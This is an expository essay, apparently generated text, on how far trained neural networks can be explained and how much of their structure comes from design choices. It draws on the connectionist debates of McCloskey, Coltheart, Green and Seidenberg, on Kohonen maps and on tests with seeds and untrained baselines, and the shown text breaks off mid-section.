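# Explaining trained neural networks, and how much of their organisation their designers impose

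## What the designer sets and what training sets

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many simple units and the weighted connections between them. A designer chooses the units and connections, supplies examples of the task, and runs a learning rule that adjusts the strengths of the connections until the outputs come close to the right answers. Nobody writes out the steps the network follows to do the task. These networks now translate text, recognise images and write computer code.

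A designer can train a network that performs well and still be unable to say why it does. The designer also makes many decisions before training starts, so an investigator may credit learning with organisation that really came from one of those decisions. The connectionists, who used neural networks as models of mental processes in the 1980s and 1990s, argued over both problems while working with small networks. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks, face the same problems in models with billions of weights.

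### Units, weights and a small example

Each unit holds a number, its activation. Input units take their activations from outside the network, and output units give its answer. The units in between are called hidden units. The task specifies what the outputs should be for each input, but not what a hidden unit should represent. Designers usually arrange units in layers, with activation passing from the input layer through the hidden layers to the output layer.

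Every connection has a weight, which may be positive or negative. To find its new activation, a unit multiplies each incoming activation by the weight on that connection, adds up the products, adds a constant of its own (its bias), and puts the total through an activation function:

$$x_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\, y_i + b_j, \qquad y_j = f(x_j)$$

Here $y_i$ is the activation of unit $i$, $w_{ji}$ is the weight on the connection from unit $i$ to unit $j$, $b_j$ is the bias of unit $j$, and $f$ is the activation function. The simplest $f$ is a threshold function, which turns the unit on (1) if its weighted input exceeds a threshold and off (0) otherwise. A bias is equivalent to a threshold with the opposite sign.

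The standard small example is exclusive-or, where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network without hidden units can't do this, because if each input alone pushes the output unit over its threshold, the two together push it further over, when they should leave it off. *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) shows that one hidden unit is enough. In its hand-set solution, both inputs connect to the hidden unit with weight +1, and the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it comes on only when both inputs are on. Both inputs also connect directly to the output unit with weight +1, the hidden unit connects to it with weight −2, and the output threshold is 0.5. When both inputs are on, the output unit receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0 and stays off.

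They then used a learning rule to find the weights. For this they replaced the threshold with the logistic function, $f(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. After 558 sweeps through the four input patterns, each input had a weight of −6.4 to the hidden unit and −4.2 to the output unit. The weight from the hidden unit to the output unit was about −9.4, and the output unit had a bias of 6.3. If the hidden unit's bias is 2.2, the activations are as follows.

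| Inputs | Hidden unit, set by hand | Output, set by hand | Hidden unit, trained | Output, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.88 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.11 |

Both networks solve the problem, but the hidden unit set by hand detects "both inputs on", while the trained one detects "neither input on". In the trained network, the direct connections handle the case where both are on. Rumelhart and colleagues call the second solution a sort of mirror image of the first. Even when a network has only seven adjustable numbers, an investigator who knows the task still has to examine the network to find out what its hidden unit represents.

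### How training finds the weights

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a short letter in *Nature* that became the standard reference for the method, use the squared difference between what each output unit does and what it should do:

$$E = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_c \sum_j \left(y_{j,c} - d_{j,c}\right)^2$$

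The index $c$ runs over the training cases and $j$ over the output units, $y$ is the actual activation and $d$ the desired one. With the data held fixed, $E$ depends only on the weights and biases, so one can picture it as a landscape with a height for every possible setting of them. Gradient descent starts somewhere in this landscape and repeatedly steps downhill. Each weight changes in proportion to the slope of the error with respect to that weight:

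$$\Delta w = -\varepsilon\, \frac{\partial E}{\partial w}$$

The constant $\varepsilon$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Rumelhart and colleagues usually also used momentum, which adds a fraction of the previous step to the current one and speeds up progress along narrow valleys.

The slope is easy to work out for a weight that leads into an output unit, because the task supplies the unit's desired activation. A hidden unit has no desired activation. For years this was the obstacle, because it left unclear which connections deep in the network were responsible for a wrong answer. LibreTexts' *Empiricism and Internal Representations* credits the revival of connectionism in the 1980s to the solution of this "credit assignment problem". The solution depends on a smooth activation function, which makes it possible to use calculus to determine how the total error would change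 if a single deep connection changed slightly.

The training procedure, backpropagation, makes two passes through the network. In the forward pass, activation runs from the inputs to the outputs. The backward pass starts at the output units, where each unit's error signal is the difference (desired minus actual activation) times the slope of its activation function at that point. To get a hidden unit's error signal, the procedure multiplies the error signal of each unit that the hidden unit feeds by the connecting weight, adds up the products, and multiplies the sum by the hidden unit's own slope. It repeats this layer by layer back to the inputs. Each weight changes by the learning rate times the error signal of the receiving unit times the activation of the sending unit.

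Early in training the weights are small, so a logistic unit's output is near 0.5, where its slope is 0.25. Suppose an output unit is at 0.5 and its target is 0.9. Its error signal is (0.9 − 0.5) × 0.25 = 0.1, and with a learning rate of 0.5 the weight from an active input unit rises by 0.05. If a hidden unit is also at 0.5 and its weight to the output is 0.2, its error signal is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.005, and a weight from an active input to this hidden unit rises by only 0.0025. A hidden unit's error signal depends on how strongly the unit already influences the output, so the initial weights affect what each hidden unit becomes.

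Training that reduces error step by step can get stuck in a local minimum, where the error is lower than at nearby points but not the lowest possible. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and this happened twice. They found the result encouraging but said they did not know how common such failures were in general.

### Choices that come before training

Backpropagation changes only the weights and biases. The designer sets everything else about a training run, including some things that look like routine details. The exclusive-or experiments show how much each choice can matter.

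- The encoding is the scheme that turns things in the world into input and output activations. Suppose the designer adds a third input unit that is on whenever the first two are both on. Exclusive-or then needs no hidden unit at all, because the designer has done the hidden unit's work in advance.
- The architecture comprises the units, their arrangement in layers and the connections allowed between them. Both of the failed runs had two hidden units and no direct connections from input to output. Size matters for speed too: Yves Chauvin, a student in the San Diego laboratory, found that going from 2 hidden units to 32 cut the average number of presentations needed from about 245 to about 120. A designer may also freeze any weights that training should leave alone.
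- The objective is the quantity that training reduces, here the squared error, together with the target values. A logistic unit reaches 0 or 1 only with infinitely large weights, so Rumelhart and colleagues typically set the targets at 0.1 and 0.9.
- The data and their order settle what the network can learn from. The exclusive-or network saw all four possible inputs, so its success is no evidence about generalisation to new cases. The designer also decides whether to change the weights after every case or only after a full sweep.
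- The initial weights have to differ from one another. If they all start equal, the hidden units receive identical error signals, make identical changes and can never come to do different jobs. The remedy is to start from small random values, which in practice means that a seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices, becomes part of the design.
- The learning rate does more than set the pace. One of the stuck networks was still giving 0.5 for two of the four patterns after 6,587 presentations of each, at a learning rate of 0.25. At 0.5 or above the same network escaped. Chauvin found that with eight hidden units, rates above 0.75 made learning unstable.
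- The stopping rule says when the network counts as trained. Chauvin stopped at an error of 0.01 per pattern.

Every learner needs an architecture and an encoding, so the list is not a criticism of the method. But when a trained network turns out to contain some orderly structure, any item on the list might be the reason.

### The hope of a network that organises itself

The people who built the first learning networks hoped to impose little organisation on them. Turing (1948) described "unorganised machines", which were networks of simple logic gates with largely random wiring, in *Intelligent Machinery*. He wrote the report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, and it stayed unpublished until 1968. In one version of the machine, every connection contained a small switching device that let a teacher alter the machine's behaviour from outside, much as education alters a child. Turing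 thought that an infant's cortex was a machine of this sort. By 1950 he also expected that the teacher of a learning machine would often have little idea of what was going on inside it.

Ten years after the report, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt proposed a network with a learning rule that he could analyse mathematically. In *The Perceptron*, Rosenblatt (1958) assumed that the important networks of a nervous system are largely random at birth, with few genetic constraints, and that their organisation develops through contact with an environment. His perceptron randomly connected a "retina" of sensory units to a set of association units, which drove the responses. In simulations on an IBM 704 computer, he showed one version a random series of stimuli from two dissimilar classes and reinforced every response, right or wrong. The perceptron came to give one response to the first class and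 the other to the second. Rosenblatt called this "spontaneous" concept formation.

The same paper reports that when the designer clusters the connections from the retina around a point instead of scattering them at random, the association units become sensitive to contours and the perceptron performs better. Rosenblatt also acknowledged that the perceptron could learn to name an object on the left, but that naming the object left of the square, which requires recognising a relation between two stimuli, was generally too hard for it.

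Learning in the perceptron also did not change the connections that determine what an association unit responds to. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore argued that the intermediate units of perceptrons are not true hidden units, because they do not learn representations. They wanted a rule that would let an "arbitrarily connected" network develop an internal structure suited to its task, and they placed this work in a line of attempts to design "self-organizing" networks. They claimed that a simple, general-purpose procedure could construct the right representations without anyone specifying them, though they did not claim that brains learn by backpropagation.

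The letter's aim is broader than its two main examples, a detector of mirror symmetry and a network that stores two family trees. Both are layered networks with no connections within a layer or running backwards, the kind to which the simplest form of the procedure applies. The symmetry detector has six input units, two hidden units and one output unit, which should be on when the pattern of ones and zeros reads the same in both directions. Training took 1,425 sweeps through the 64 possible patterns. In the trained network, each pair of inputs at equal distances from the centre has weights of equal size and opposite sign, so a symmetrical pattern cancels to zero at both hidden units. They stay off, and the output comes on. On each side of the centre the weights are in the ratio 1:2:4, so every half-pattern has a different total and only its mirror image can cancel it. The two hidden units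 have the same weights with the signs reversed, so any asymmetrical pattern turns one of them on, which turns the output off.

An investigator can explain why this network works, down to the last weight, because it has fourteen weights and three biases. It is much less clear whether anyone could do the same for a network a thousand times that size, or what would count as an explanation if they couldn't. So the first question is whether, and in what sense, an investigator can explain why a trained network succeeds.

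The symmetry detector arrived at its 1:2:4 ratio during training; its designers did not specify it. In the published version of the 1985 chapter, Rumelhart and colleagues describe another run, which reached the same ratio after 1,208 presentations of each pattern, and say they were surprised that two hidden units always sufficed. This suggests that the ratio came from learning, since it did not depend on one lucky set of initial weights. But both runs used the same six-unit encoding, two hidden units and complete set of patterns, and a network that small may have had few other ways to succeed. To find out how much of the structure comes from training, someone would have to change the design and see whether the structure remains.

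## The argument that a successful network explains little

A patient reader can work through the symmetry detector's seventeen numbers and say why it succeeds. By the late 1980s psychologists were training much larger networks to read words aloud or form past tenses, and offering them as contributions to the theory of how people do these things. In *Networks and Theories*, the cognitive psychologist Michael McCloskey (1991) argued that connectionist networks are neither theories nor simulations of theories.

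In an ordinary simulation, a psychologist starts with a theory of memory, say, and writes a program whose steps follow the theory. If the program then makes the mistakes people make, the theory gains some credit, and anyone who wants to know what the theory claims can read the program. With a trained network, the right answers come first and nobody has written down any steps. McCloskey's argument, in numbered premises, runs like this:

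1. A trained network reproduces some piece of human behaviour.
2. An explanation of the behaviour has to say which properties of the network produce it, and how.
3. The learning rule found the weights. The modeller did not choose them, and so does not know, just from having built the network, which of its properties matter.
4. The general principles of connectionism (simple units, weighted connections, gradual learning) hold for a great many networks, including ones that behave quite differently. They do not single out this network or say how it works.
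5. So the network is not itself a theory of the behaviour.

Premises 2 and 4 concern what an explanation has to contain and what follows from general principles, so better tools would not change either. Premise 1 has to be checked against the data for each network. Premise 3 combines two claims. The first, that a learning rule found the weights, is true of every trained network. The second, that the modeller is ignorant of how the network works, depends on the tools of the time and stops being true once somebody manages to analyse the network. The conclusion is therefore much safer for a newly trained network than for one that researchers have studied for years.

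McCloskey accepts that networks can help psychologists develop theories, and objects only to treating a working network as a finished theory.

### The reading model

McCloskey's test case was Mark Seidenberg and James McClelland's 1989 network, which reads single English words aloud. Reading English aloud is hard to model because the same letters can have different sounds. People can pronounce an invented word such as *zint*, which suggests that they have rules for turning letters into sounds. But those rules give the wrong pronunciation for *pint*, *yacht* and *colonel*.

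*Connectionist Modelling and Cognitive Psychology* describes the account of reading aloud that was widely accepted at the time, which Coltheart, who wrote the paper, had defended himself. On this account, readers had two routes from print to speech. One looks up whole words in a mental dictionary and handles exceptions to the general rules of pronunciation. The other applies those rules and handles strings of letters the reader has never seen.

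Seidenberg and McClelland's network had an input layer that encoded spelling, one hidden layer, and an output layer that encoded pronunciation. They gave it no dictionary or rules. Backpropagation set the weights, and the same connections had to handle regular words, exceptions and invented words.

Seidenberg later listed what he thought the model implied about human readers, and Goldsmith (1998) repeats the list in *Connectionist Modeling and Theorizing*. The broad claims are that readers have no explicit entries for words, and that a single process deals with all three kinds of letter string. The list also includes narrower claims, such as that parts of words, like the *-int* in *pint*, affect how people pronounce the whole. Another is that the effect of a word's frequency is linked to the effect of how consistently its spelling maps to its sound, which the model revealed. The modellers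 held some of these views before they built the network and arrived at others by working with it.

These are real claims about reading that psychologists can test, but they fall short of what premise 2 requires. They describe what the network lacks and which features of a word influence its output, but not how the hidden units get *pint* right without mispronouncing *mint*, or what would have to change inside the network for it to get one of them wrong.

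### How much a match with behaviour is worth

Even premise 1 supports the modeller's case less than it seems to. Massaro (1988), in *Some criticisms of connectionist models of human performance*, objected that networks can also fit results that people never produce. For example, the exclusive-or network from the previous section can compute any of the sixteen possible yes-or-no rules for two binary inputs, given suitable settings of its seven adjustable numbers. Suppose an experimenter finds that people press a button when exactly one of two lights is on. The network can fit that result, but it could have fitted the opposite result just as well, so the fit doesn't help explain why people follow one rule and not the other.

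Green (2001), in *Scientific Models, Connectionist Networks, and Cognitive Science*, makes the related point from the philosophy of science that infinitely many theories can capture any finite set of data. A network that gives the right responses has captured the data, but this is no reason to believe it does so the way people do.

McClelland (1988), in *Connectionist Models and Psychological Evidence*, offers a partial answer. Modellers who set weights by hand usually keep them as uniform as possible, to limit how many numbers they must adjust. When a network learns, its weights can take any values, and modellers limit their choices instead by applying one learning rule to every connection. This leaves them less room to tinker, but it doesn't limit what the network could have been trained to do, because they also choose the training patterns. McClelland says that assumptions about those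 patterns often play a major part in whether a model succeeds.

A network's errors are better evidence than its correct answers, because training pushes it towards correct answers. McClelland and Rumelhart trained a network to turn the root form of an English verb into its past tense. Because most verbs follow the regular pattern, their weight changes reinforce one another, and at certain stages of learning the network can treat an irregular verb as if it were regular. Children between about three and five do the same when they say "goed" or "taked". Psychologists had taken this as a sign that the child had discovered a rule, but the network had no explicit rule. McClelland accepts that the model has serious shortcomings, which other researchers had documented, and that it is not a correct account of how people form past tenses. He values it for showing that the mistake does not require a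 rule.

A working network can refute a claim that something can't be done, even if nobody understands the network. Coltheart had claimed that no single procedure could read both *pint* and *zint* correctly. In 1993 David Plaut and McClelland answered with a second reading network, which they said did so. Coltheart concedes that if they were right, his argument from impossibility fails, and only experiments on human readers can decide whether people use one route or two. To show that people do a task the way a network does, a psychologist needs to know how the network does it.

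### What the units stand for

In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, Green (1998) asks what inside a network could meet premise 2. Theories often contain things that nobody can observe, and he thinks each of them must do a particular job to belong in the theory. Mendel never saw a gene, but every gene in his theory was responsible for a trait. Similarly, one symbolic computer model of grammar has a rule named ATTACH-NOUN, and without it the model would stop attaching nouns to noun phrases.

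Green then argues that probably nothing in particular justifies unit 123 in a connectionist network, since the network would do about as well without it. If a network of 326 units predicts some behaviour correctly, nobody concludes that the mind uses 326 units for it, because 325 or 350 might have worked too.

Green imagines a historian who trains a network on the economic and political conditions before a number of uprisings. The network has 72 hidden units, and its outputs are the possible outcomes, such as a revolution or a suppressed revolt. It predicts the outcomes correctly. Green thinks the historian has still learned very little about revolutions, because none of the hidden units corresponds to a leader, a party or anything else in history. He adds that if someone could interpret what goes on inside the network, that would increase our knowledge.

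Green trained a network, LOGINET2, on 80 per cent of the standard transformations of propositional logic, such as rewriting "if p then q" as "not-p or q", and it got the remaining 20 per cent right. Its input and output units stood for logical expressions, but he says the activity of its hidden layer simply cannot be characterised in logical terms. His argument doesn't establish a claim that strong. In the exclusive-or network, a weight of −6.4 doesn't stand for anything in logic, but the hidden unit it leads to has a logical description, "neither input on". Someone had to work that description out, and in a larger network such a description may apply to a pattern across many units.

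Goldsmith replies that Green looks for the theory in individual units and weights, when the theoretical terms of connectionism refer to properties of whole networks. Goldsmith's main example is a study in which Plaut and Tim Shallice re-examined an earlier model of deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage. Patients make visual errors, reading a word as one that looks like it, and semantic errors, reading it as one with a related meaning. The earlier model produced both kinds of error when it was damaged.

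Plaut and Shallice wanted to know which features of the model were responsible. They varied the definition of the task, the number of units and how they were connected, the training procedure, and the way of evaluating the network before and after damage. The pattern of errors hardly changed. In all the versions, the familiar patterns of activity, which corresponded to word meanings, had become stable attractors. An attractor is a pattern that the network settles into when it starts from a similar one.

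This is a good answer to the question about 326 units, because the modeller makes no claim about the number of units and can show that it doesn't matter. Green had anticipated a similar reply and thought it too weak, because a theorist who gives up the details and defends only "some network of this general sort" leaves little for an experiment to refute. But attractors are a fairly specific proposal, and a critic could refute it by finding a network that produces both kinds of error without them. If every version in the comparison had attractors, though, the results can rule out the features that varied as causes of the errors, but they can't show that attractors are the cause. That would also require testing a version without attractors.

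Goldsmith also says that scientists, not models, put forward theories, and that the end product of modelling is an article in which the researcher states and defends a set of ideas. This nearly grants McCloskey's conclusion. The two differ mainly in how much they think modellers had already worked out.

Green saw one other way to give the units a meaning, which was to treat them as literal models of neurons, but he didn't expect connectionists to like it. Francis Crick and Chiko Asanuma had listed five properties of typical network units that are rare or unknown in neurons. Green thought the most important was that a single unit can excite some units and inhibit others, which few neurons in the mammalian brain do. A modeller who treated units as neurons would have to give up such units, and perhaps much of the network's performance. Goldsmith sees no need for this. He argues that connectionist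 theories describe a procedure for doing a task, much as a description of software does, and that psychologists can judge them by their predictions without settling how the brain carries the procedure out.

### Weights that nobody chose

Coltheart argues for premise 3 in detail by distinguishing the network architecture, which the modeller chooses, from the functional architecture, which is the way the trained network does the task and is produced by backpropagation. Psychologists who ask whether people read by one route or two are asking about functional architecture.

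Plaut and McClelland faced this problem with their 1993 network. They had designed it with one route, but training could have divided the hidden units into two groups, one for exceptions and one for general rules. They had to analyse the network to find out whether this had happened, and they found no sign of hidden units dedicated to exception words.

Coltheart was not satisfied, because the network had only 100 hidden units and its training set of about 3,000 words contained about 700 exceptions. With enough units to give each exception its own, the result might have been different. He had a similar worry about the initial weights, which are random and may determine which solution the network reaches if several exist. People might use a different one. So an investigator who works out how one network reads may have learned about a solution that depends on an arbitrary number of hidden units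 or arbitrary initial weights.

Coltheart concludes that psychologists should work out the functional architecture first and then wire it into the network by hand. He writes that his enthusiasm for connectionist models does not extend to models that train themselves.

One of McClelland's examples suggests that this would solve less than it seems to. Before the reading network, he and Rumelhart had built the interactive-activation model of how people recognise printed letters. Each of its units is labelled as standing for a feature of letters, a letter or a whole word. Consistent units at neighbouring levels excite each other, and competing units at the same level inhibit each other. When a word appears, the word units it activates send activation back to the units for their letters, which makes the letters easier to see.

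McClelland and Rumelhart expected this help to be greater for the *c* in *clue* than for the *c* in *cake*. If the first letter is unclear, *clue* has only two common rivals, *blue* and *glue*, while *cake* has about ten. But an experiment by James Johnston had found no such difference between the two kinds of word, which seemed to count against the model. When McClelland and Rumelhart ran the simulation, it showed no difference either. They found two reasons. The unit for *cake*, which gets the most activation, suppresses its rivals before they become very active. *Cake* also partly activates *coke*, *cafe*, *care* and several other words that begin with *c* and so support the right letter, whereas *clue* activates only *club*.

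McClelland and Rumelhart knew what every unit in this model stood for and still predicted its behaviour wrongly. The difference between a hand-built network and a trained one is therefore smaller than premise 3 implies. In both cases the modeller has to run and study the network to learn why it behaves as it does. Labelled units made this much easier in their model, because the explanation could refer to words and letters from the start.

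Whether anyone can do the same for a trained network is an empirical question. Goldsmith says there is "no principled limit" on understanding how networks function. By 1998 he could cite about a dozen studies with methods for probing them, though he admits that much remained to be done. Later work supports him in at least some cases. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) describes a network that Nuno Gonçalves and Andrew Welchman trained to judge depth from pairs of images. They traced its connection weights and found that it worked mainly by suppressing false matches between the two images, a strategy they had not built in.

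### General principles and particular networks

McClelland thinks a model is useful because it makes a vague principle precise enough to have consequences. In the 1970s he began to suspect that information flows continuously through the stages of perception, so that one stage doesn't have to finish before the next begins. The idea had no clear implications when stated in words. When he put it into a model, he found that two experimental factors could affect different stages and still interact in their effects on people's responses. Psychologists had routinely treated such an interaction as proof that both factors acted on the same stage.

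But McClelland agrees with much of premise 4. He writes that experiments test particular models, and that the connectionist framework "cannot really be tested as such". The framework is a formal system for building models, and its value will become clear only over time. If a reading network fails, the modeller can blame the encoding or the number of hidden units and keep the connectionist principles. By the same reasoning, a reading network's success can't be credited entirely to those principles.

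Seidenberg (1993), in *Connectionist Models and Cognitive Theory*, replies more directly. He borrows Noam Chomsky's distinction between descriptive and explanatory theories. A descriptive theory starts from experimental results on a topic, organises them and predicts new ones. An explanatory theory derives the results from a few concepts that researchers have independent reasons to accept. The two-route account of reading would be descriptive if researchers had added the second route only because one route couldn't account for the data. Seidenberg wants psychologists to derive the facts about reading from general connectionist principles together with conditions specific to reading, such as how English spelling relates to sound.

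Seidenberg can therefore accept that the principles alone don't determine a network, since he never meant them to. But his reply depends heavily on the specific conditions. The relation between spelling and sound is a fact about English that a theory of reading should include, whereas the number of hidden units is the modeller's choice. If the network's behaviour depends on that number, the explanation has to include it too, and then the explanation no longer follows from principles that someone had independent reason to accept.

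Philosophers still defend versions of this reply. *The New Associationism* (2026) sets aside whether human brains contain anything like a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, and looks for lessons about human learning in the general structure of how today's AI learns. Other researchers have since tried to explain particular networks by their learning rules, a more demanding test of the same idea.

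Seymour Papert distrusted general principles of this kind. In *One AI or Many?*, Papert (1988) accuses both connectionists and their symbolic rivals of thinking that a mechanism common to many systems explains them all. He says that knowing how life began wouldn't tell a biologist how a tiger looks. He wanted researchers to ask which tasks a given kind of network is good for. In *Perceptrons*, their 1969 book on the limits of simple networks, he and Marvin Minsky had found that a small single-layer network can easily tell triangles from squares, but only a very large one can learn whether a figure is one connected object or several.

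Papert applied the same thinking to exclusive-or. The connectionists' network needed 2,232 repetitions to learn it, which matches the 558 sweeps through four patterns in Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams's run. Papert asked whether anyone could make a theory of tasks that would explain why this one took 2,232 repetitions, and which others would take more or fewer. He contrasted this question with the reactions of believers, who could be impressed that the network learned at all, and sceptics, who could point out how slowly it learned. His question applies premise 2 to learning, and showing that the network eventually succeeds would not answer it.

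A theory of tasks could explain why exclusive-or is harder than a problem that needs no hidden unit. It couldn't predict the number 2,232 without considering the design, because the results varied with the design even though all the exclusive-or runs had the same task. An explanation of how a network learned exclusive-or therefore has to include the hidden units, the learning rate and the initial weights.

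## What self-organisation means and how to test a claim of it

If any explanation of how a network learned must include the designer's choices, an investigator needs a way to distinguish their effects from those of training. The term "self-organisation" often leaves this distinction unclear, because researchers have used it for networks trained both with and without a teacher.

### Order without a teacher

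In the strict sense, a network organises itself when nobody supplies right answers and each unit follows a simple rule of its own, yet the network as a whole becomes orderly. The Finnish researcher Teuvo Kohonen gave the best-known example in 1982, the self-organising map. Its units sit on a grid, usually a flat one, and each has as many weights as the input has numbers. When an input $x$ arrives, the program finds the unit $c$ whose weights are closest to it. This winning unit and its neighbours on the grid then move their weights towards the input:

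$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\, h_{ci}\,(x - w_i)$$

$w_i$ stands for the weights of unit $i$, and $\eta$ is the learning rate. The neighbourhood function $h_{ci}$ is 1 for the winner and falls towards 0 for units further away on the grid. The learning rate and the width of the neighbourhood shrink during training.

Suppose three units in a row have one weight each, 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and the input is 0.3. The first unit wins. If the learning rate is 0.5, and $h$ is 0.5 for the second unit and 0 for the third, the first weight moves to 0.25, the second to 0.75, and the third does not change. After many inputs spread between 0 and 1, the weights are in order along the row, either rising or falling. On a flat grid, similar inputs come to activate nearby units.

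In 1986 Ralph Linsker showed that a network could develop orderly structure when its input was random noise rather than images. He simulated a stack of layers in which each unit received connections from a small patch of the layer below, and a connection grew stronger when the activities at its two ends rose and fell together. A few layers up, units came to respond best to a light spot with a dark surround or a dark spot with a light surround. In a later layer, they responded best to edges at a particular angle. Cells in the visual system respond in similar ways.

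This order can't have come from the noise, which had none. Neighbouring units share many of their inputs because their patches overlap, so their activities are correlated even when the noise isn't. The learning rule builds on those correlations. Linsker chose both the patches and the constants in the rule. *Mechanisms for spontaneous symmetry breaking in developing visual cortex* (2021), which revisits how cells come to prefer an angle, also relies on constraints, in its case to create competition.

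### Features that nobody specified

Connectionists also spoke of self-organisation in networks in which a teacher corrected every answer. Two sceptical observers, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, an engineer, did the same in *What Artificial Experts Can and Cannot Do* (1992). They write that the modeller provides training inputs and the network "organizes itself", but on the same page they list things the designer has to choose first, including the encoding and the training cases.

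In a network like this, only the hidden units have room to organise themselves. The symmetry detector's 1:2:4 weights are a good example, because even the task doesn't require them. It requires only that every half-pattern has a different total, and weights in the ratio 3:5:6 would achieve that too, with totals of 0, 3, 5, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 14. Something about the training must have favoured 1:2:4, probably because this ratio keeps the totals further apart for a given largest weight, which makes it easier to reduce the error.

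"Emergence" is a vaguer word. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, trained a network to recognise objects, not to count, and found units tuned to the number of items in a picture. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* uses "spontaneously" both for this network and for networks with random weights, so a reader can't tell from the word whether learning produced the units.

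### Where orderly structure can come from

Suppose someone trains a flat Kohonen map on colours, and it ends up with reds in the left corner, blues in the right and a large region of greens. The designer imposed the flatness by choosing a flat grid. The map inherited the size of the green region from the training set, which contained many greens. The reds may be on the left only because of the random seed. If the designer ran the program 20 times and published the one map that looked like a painter's colour wheel, the resemblance comes from selection.

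The remaining feature is that similar colours lie side by side. This has the best claim to be self-organised, because nobody assigned the colours their places and the same thing happens with many grids, datasets and seeds. However, it depends on the neighbourhood function. If only the winning unit learns, the colours are still divided among the units, but the units' positions on the grid no longer reflect how similar their colours are.

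Anyone who claims self-organisation therefore needs to state the range of design choices across which the structure appears. That range should be wide, and nobody should have specified the structure. Structure that vanishes when the designer changes one choice is at least partly imposed, even if training was needed to produce it.

### Generalising on the designer's terms

The designer may also determine how a network treats cases it has never seen. Dreyfus and Dreyfus argued this in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), where they also complained that most hidden units in Geoffrey Hinton's family-tree network had no interpretation.

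Their argument starts from the premise, which all modellers accept, that an intelligent network has to generalise. If it has learned to give one output for several inputs, it should give the same output for further inputs of the same type. But the examples don't determine what counts as the same type. When a network gives an unexpected answer, one can equally well say that it failed to generalise or that it had been using a different definition of the type all along.

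According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, modellers get round this by choosing a family of acceptable generalisations in advance, called the hypothesis space, and designing an architecture that can produce only members of that family. After enough examples, only one member still fits, and the network gives what its designer regards as the right answers, generalising "only on the designer's terms". They conclude that such a network displays the intelligence its designer built in for one context but lacks the common sense to adapt to others.

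Exclusive-or shows how this can happen without the designer intending it. Suppose a network sees three of the four patterns and learns to output 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (0, 1) and (1, 0). Both exclusive-or and ordinary "or" fit these examples, but exclusive-or gives 0 for (1, 1) and "or" gives 1. A network without hidden units can't compute exclusive-or, so leaving them out guarantees, before training begins, that if the network gets the three examples right it will answer 1 for the fourth.

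A less restrictive architecture has the opposite problem. In their 1992 paper, Dreyfus and Dreyfus point out that a network has so many adjustable numbers that even tens of thousands of examples don't determine their values. Two networks with different initial weights or encodings can give the same answers on every training case but completely different answers on new ones. They also recount what they call a legend about an army network trained to spot tanks among trees. It did well on pictures held back from training but failed on a fresh batch, because the original pictures with tanks were taken on a sunny day and those without tanks on a cloudy one.

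Every learner needs some preference among generalisations, which computer scientists call an inductive bias. The symmetry task has 64 patterns, each with the answer yes or no. If a learner has seen 60 of them, there are 16 possible sets of answers for the other four, and each of those four patterns has the answer yes in eight sets and no in the other eight. A learner with no preference among the 16 could only guess. People need a bias as well. Dreyfus and Dreyfus themselves suggest that a network may have to share the brain's size, architecture and initial connections before it generalises in ways we find reasonable.

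A bias can also be much weaker than a list of acceptable answers. A convolutional network, a common design for images, applies the same small filters at every position in an image. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* describes such a network's local connections, shared weights and stacked layers as hardcoded knowledge of the spatial structure of natural images. This design makes the network likely to treat a cat on the left of an image like a cat on the right, but it doesn't define a cat. A present-day language model can translate text and write code with one architecture, so its designers can't have built in the right generalisations for each task separately.

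The prediction about other contexts looks wrong as a general claim, but a good part of the objection still holds. When a network generalises as its designer hoped, that alone doesn't show that training discovered the principle, since the architecture may have excluded the alternatives. Dreyfus and Dreyfus also charge that the few successes of their time came from trying many networks and publicising the one that did best on additional test cases. Selecting a network this way imposes the designer's idea of a good generalisation, even if the architecture allows many others.

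### What each test can rule out

The most direct test is to change one design choice, keep everything else the same and train again. For the symmetry detector, one could use eight inputs instead of six. Continuing the doubling pattern would give weights of 1:2:4:8, but 3:5:6:7 also gives every half-pattern a different total, and its largest weight is smaller. If the weights still doubled, the pattern would look like a general result of training on this task; otherwise, it would be a peculiarity of small networks. This test is limited because a network has too many design choices for anyone to vary them all.

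Repeating the training with different seeds guards against luck and selective reporting. If a structure appears by chance in one run out of 20, an investigator who tries 20 seeds has a 64 per cent chance of seeing it at least once. The investigator should therefore report every run, including those without the structure. But changing the seed varies only the random choices, so anything the architecture imposes will appear in every run and can easily be mistaken for something all the networks learned.

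This is why investigators also need an untrained baseline, which is the same architecture with random weights, measured in the same way. *Universal dimensions of visual representation* combines the two tests. Its main finding is that networks with varied architectures and tasks share many dimensions, meaning patterns of response across a set of images. To test whether this required learning, the investigators examined 20 untrained copies of ResNet-18, a convolutional network, with the same seeds as their trained networks. Some dimensions appeared in all 20. These came from passing natural images through layers of random filters, so their agreement between seeds was not evidence of learning.

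### Networks with random weights

Gwangsu Kim, Jaeson Jang and colleagues at the Korean university KAIST reported in 2021 that number-selective units exist in AlexNet, a well-known convolutional network, even when its weights are random. Training on objects had seemed to be the cause of such units, because Nasr and colleagues had found theirs in a trained network. Kim and colleagues traced the selectivity to units whose activity steadily rises or falls as the number of items grows. For example, a unit will respond most to five dots if it adds two inputs, one that rises until there are five dots and then levels off, and one that stays level until five and then falls. Random connections produce some combinations of this kind.

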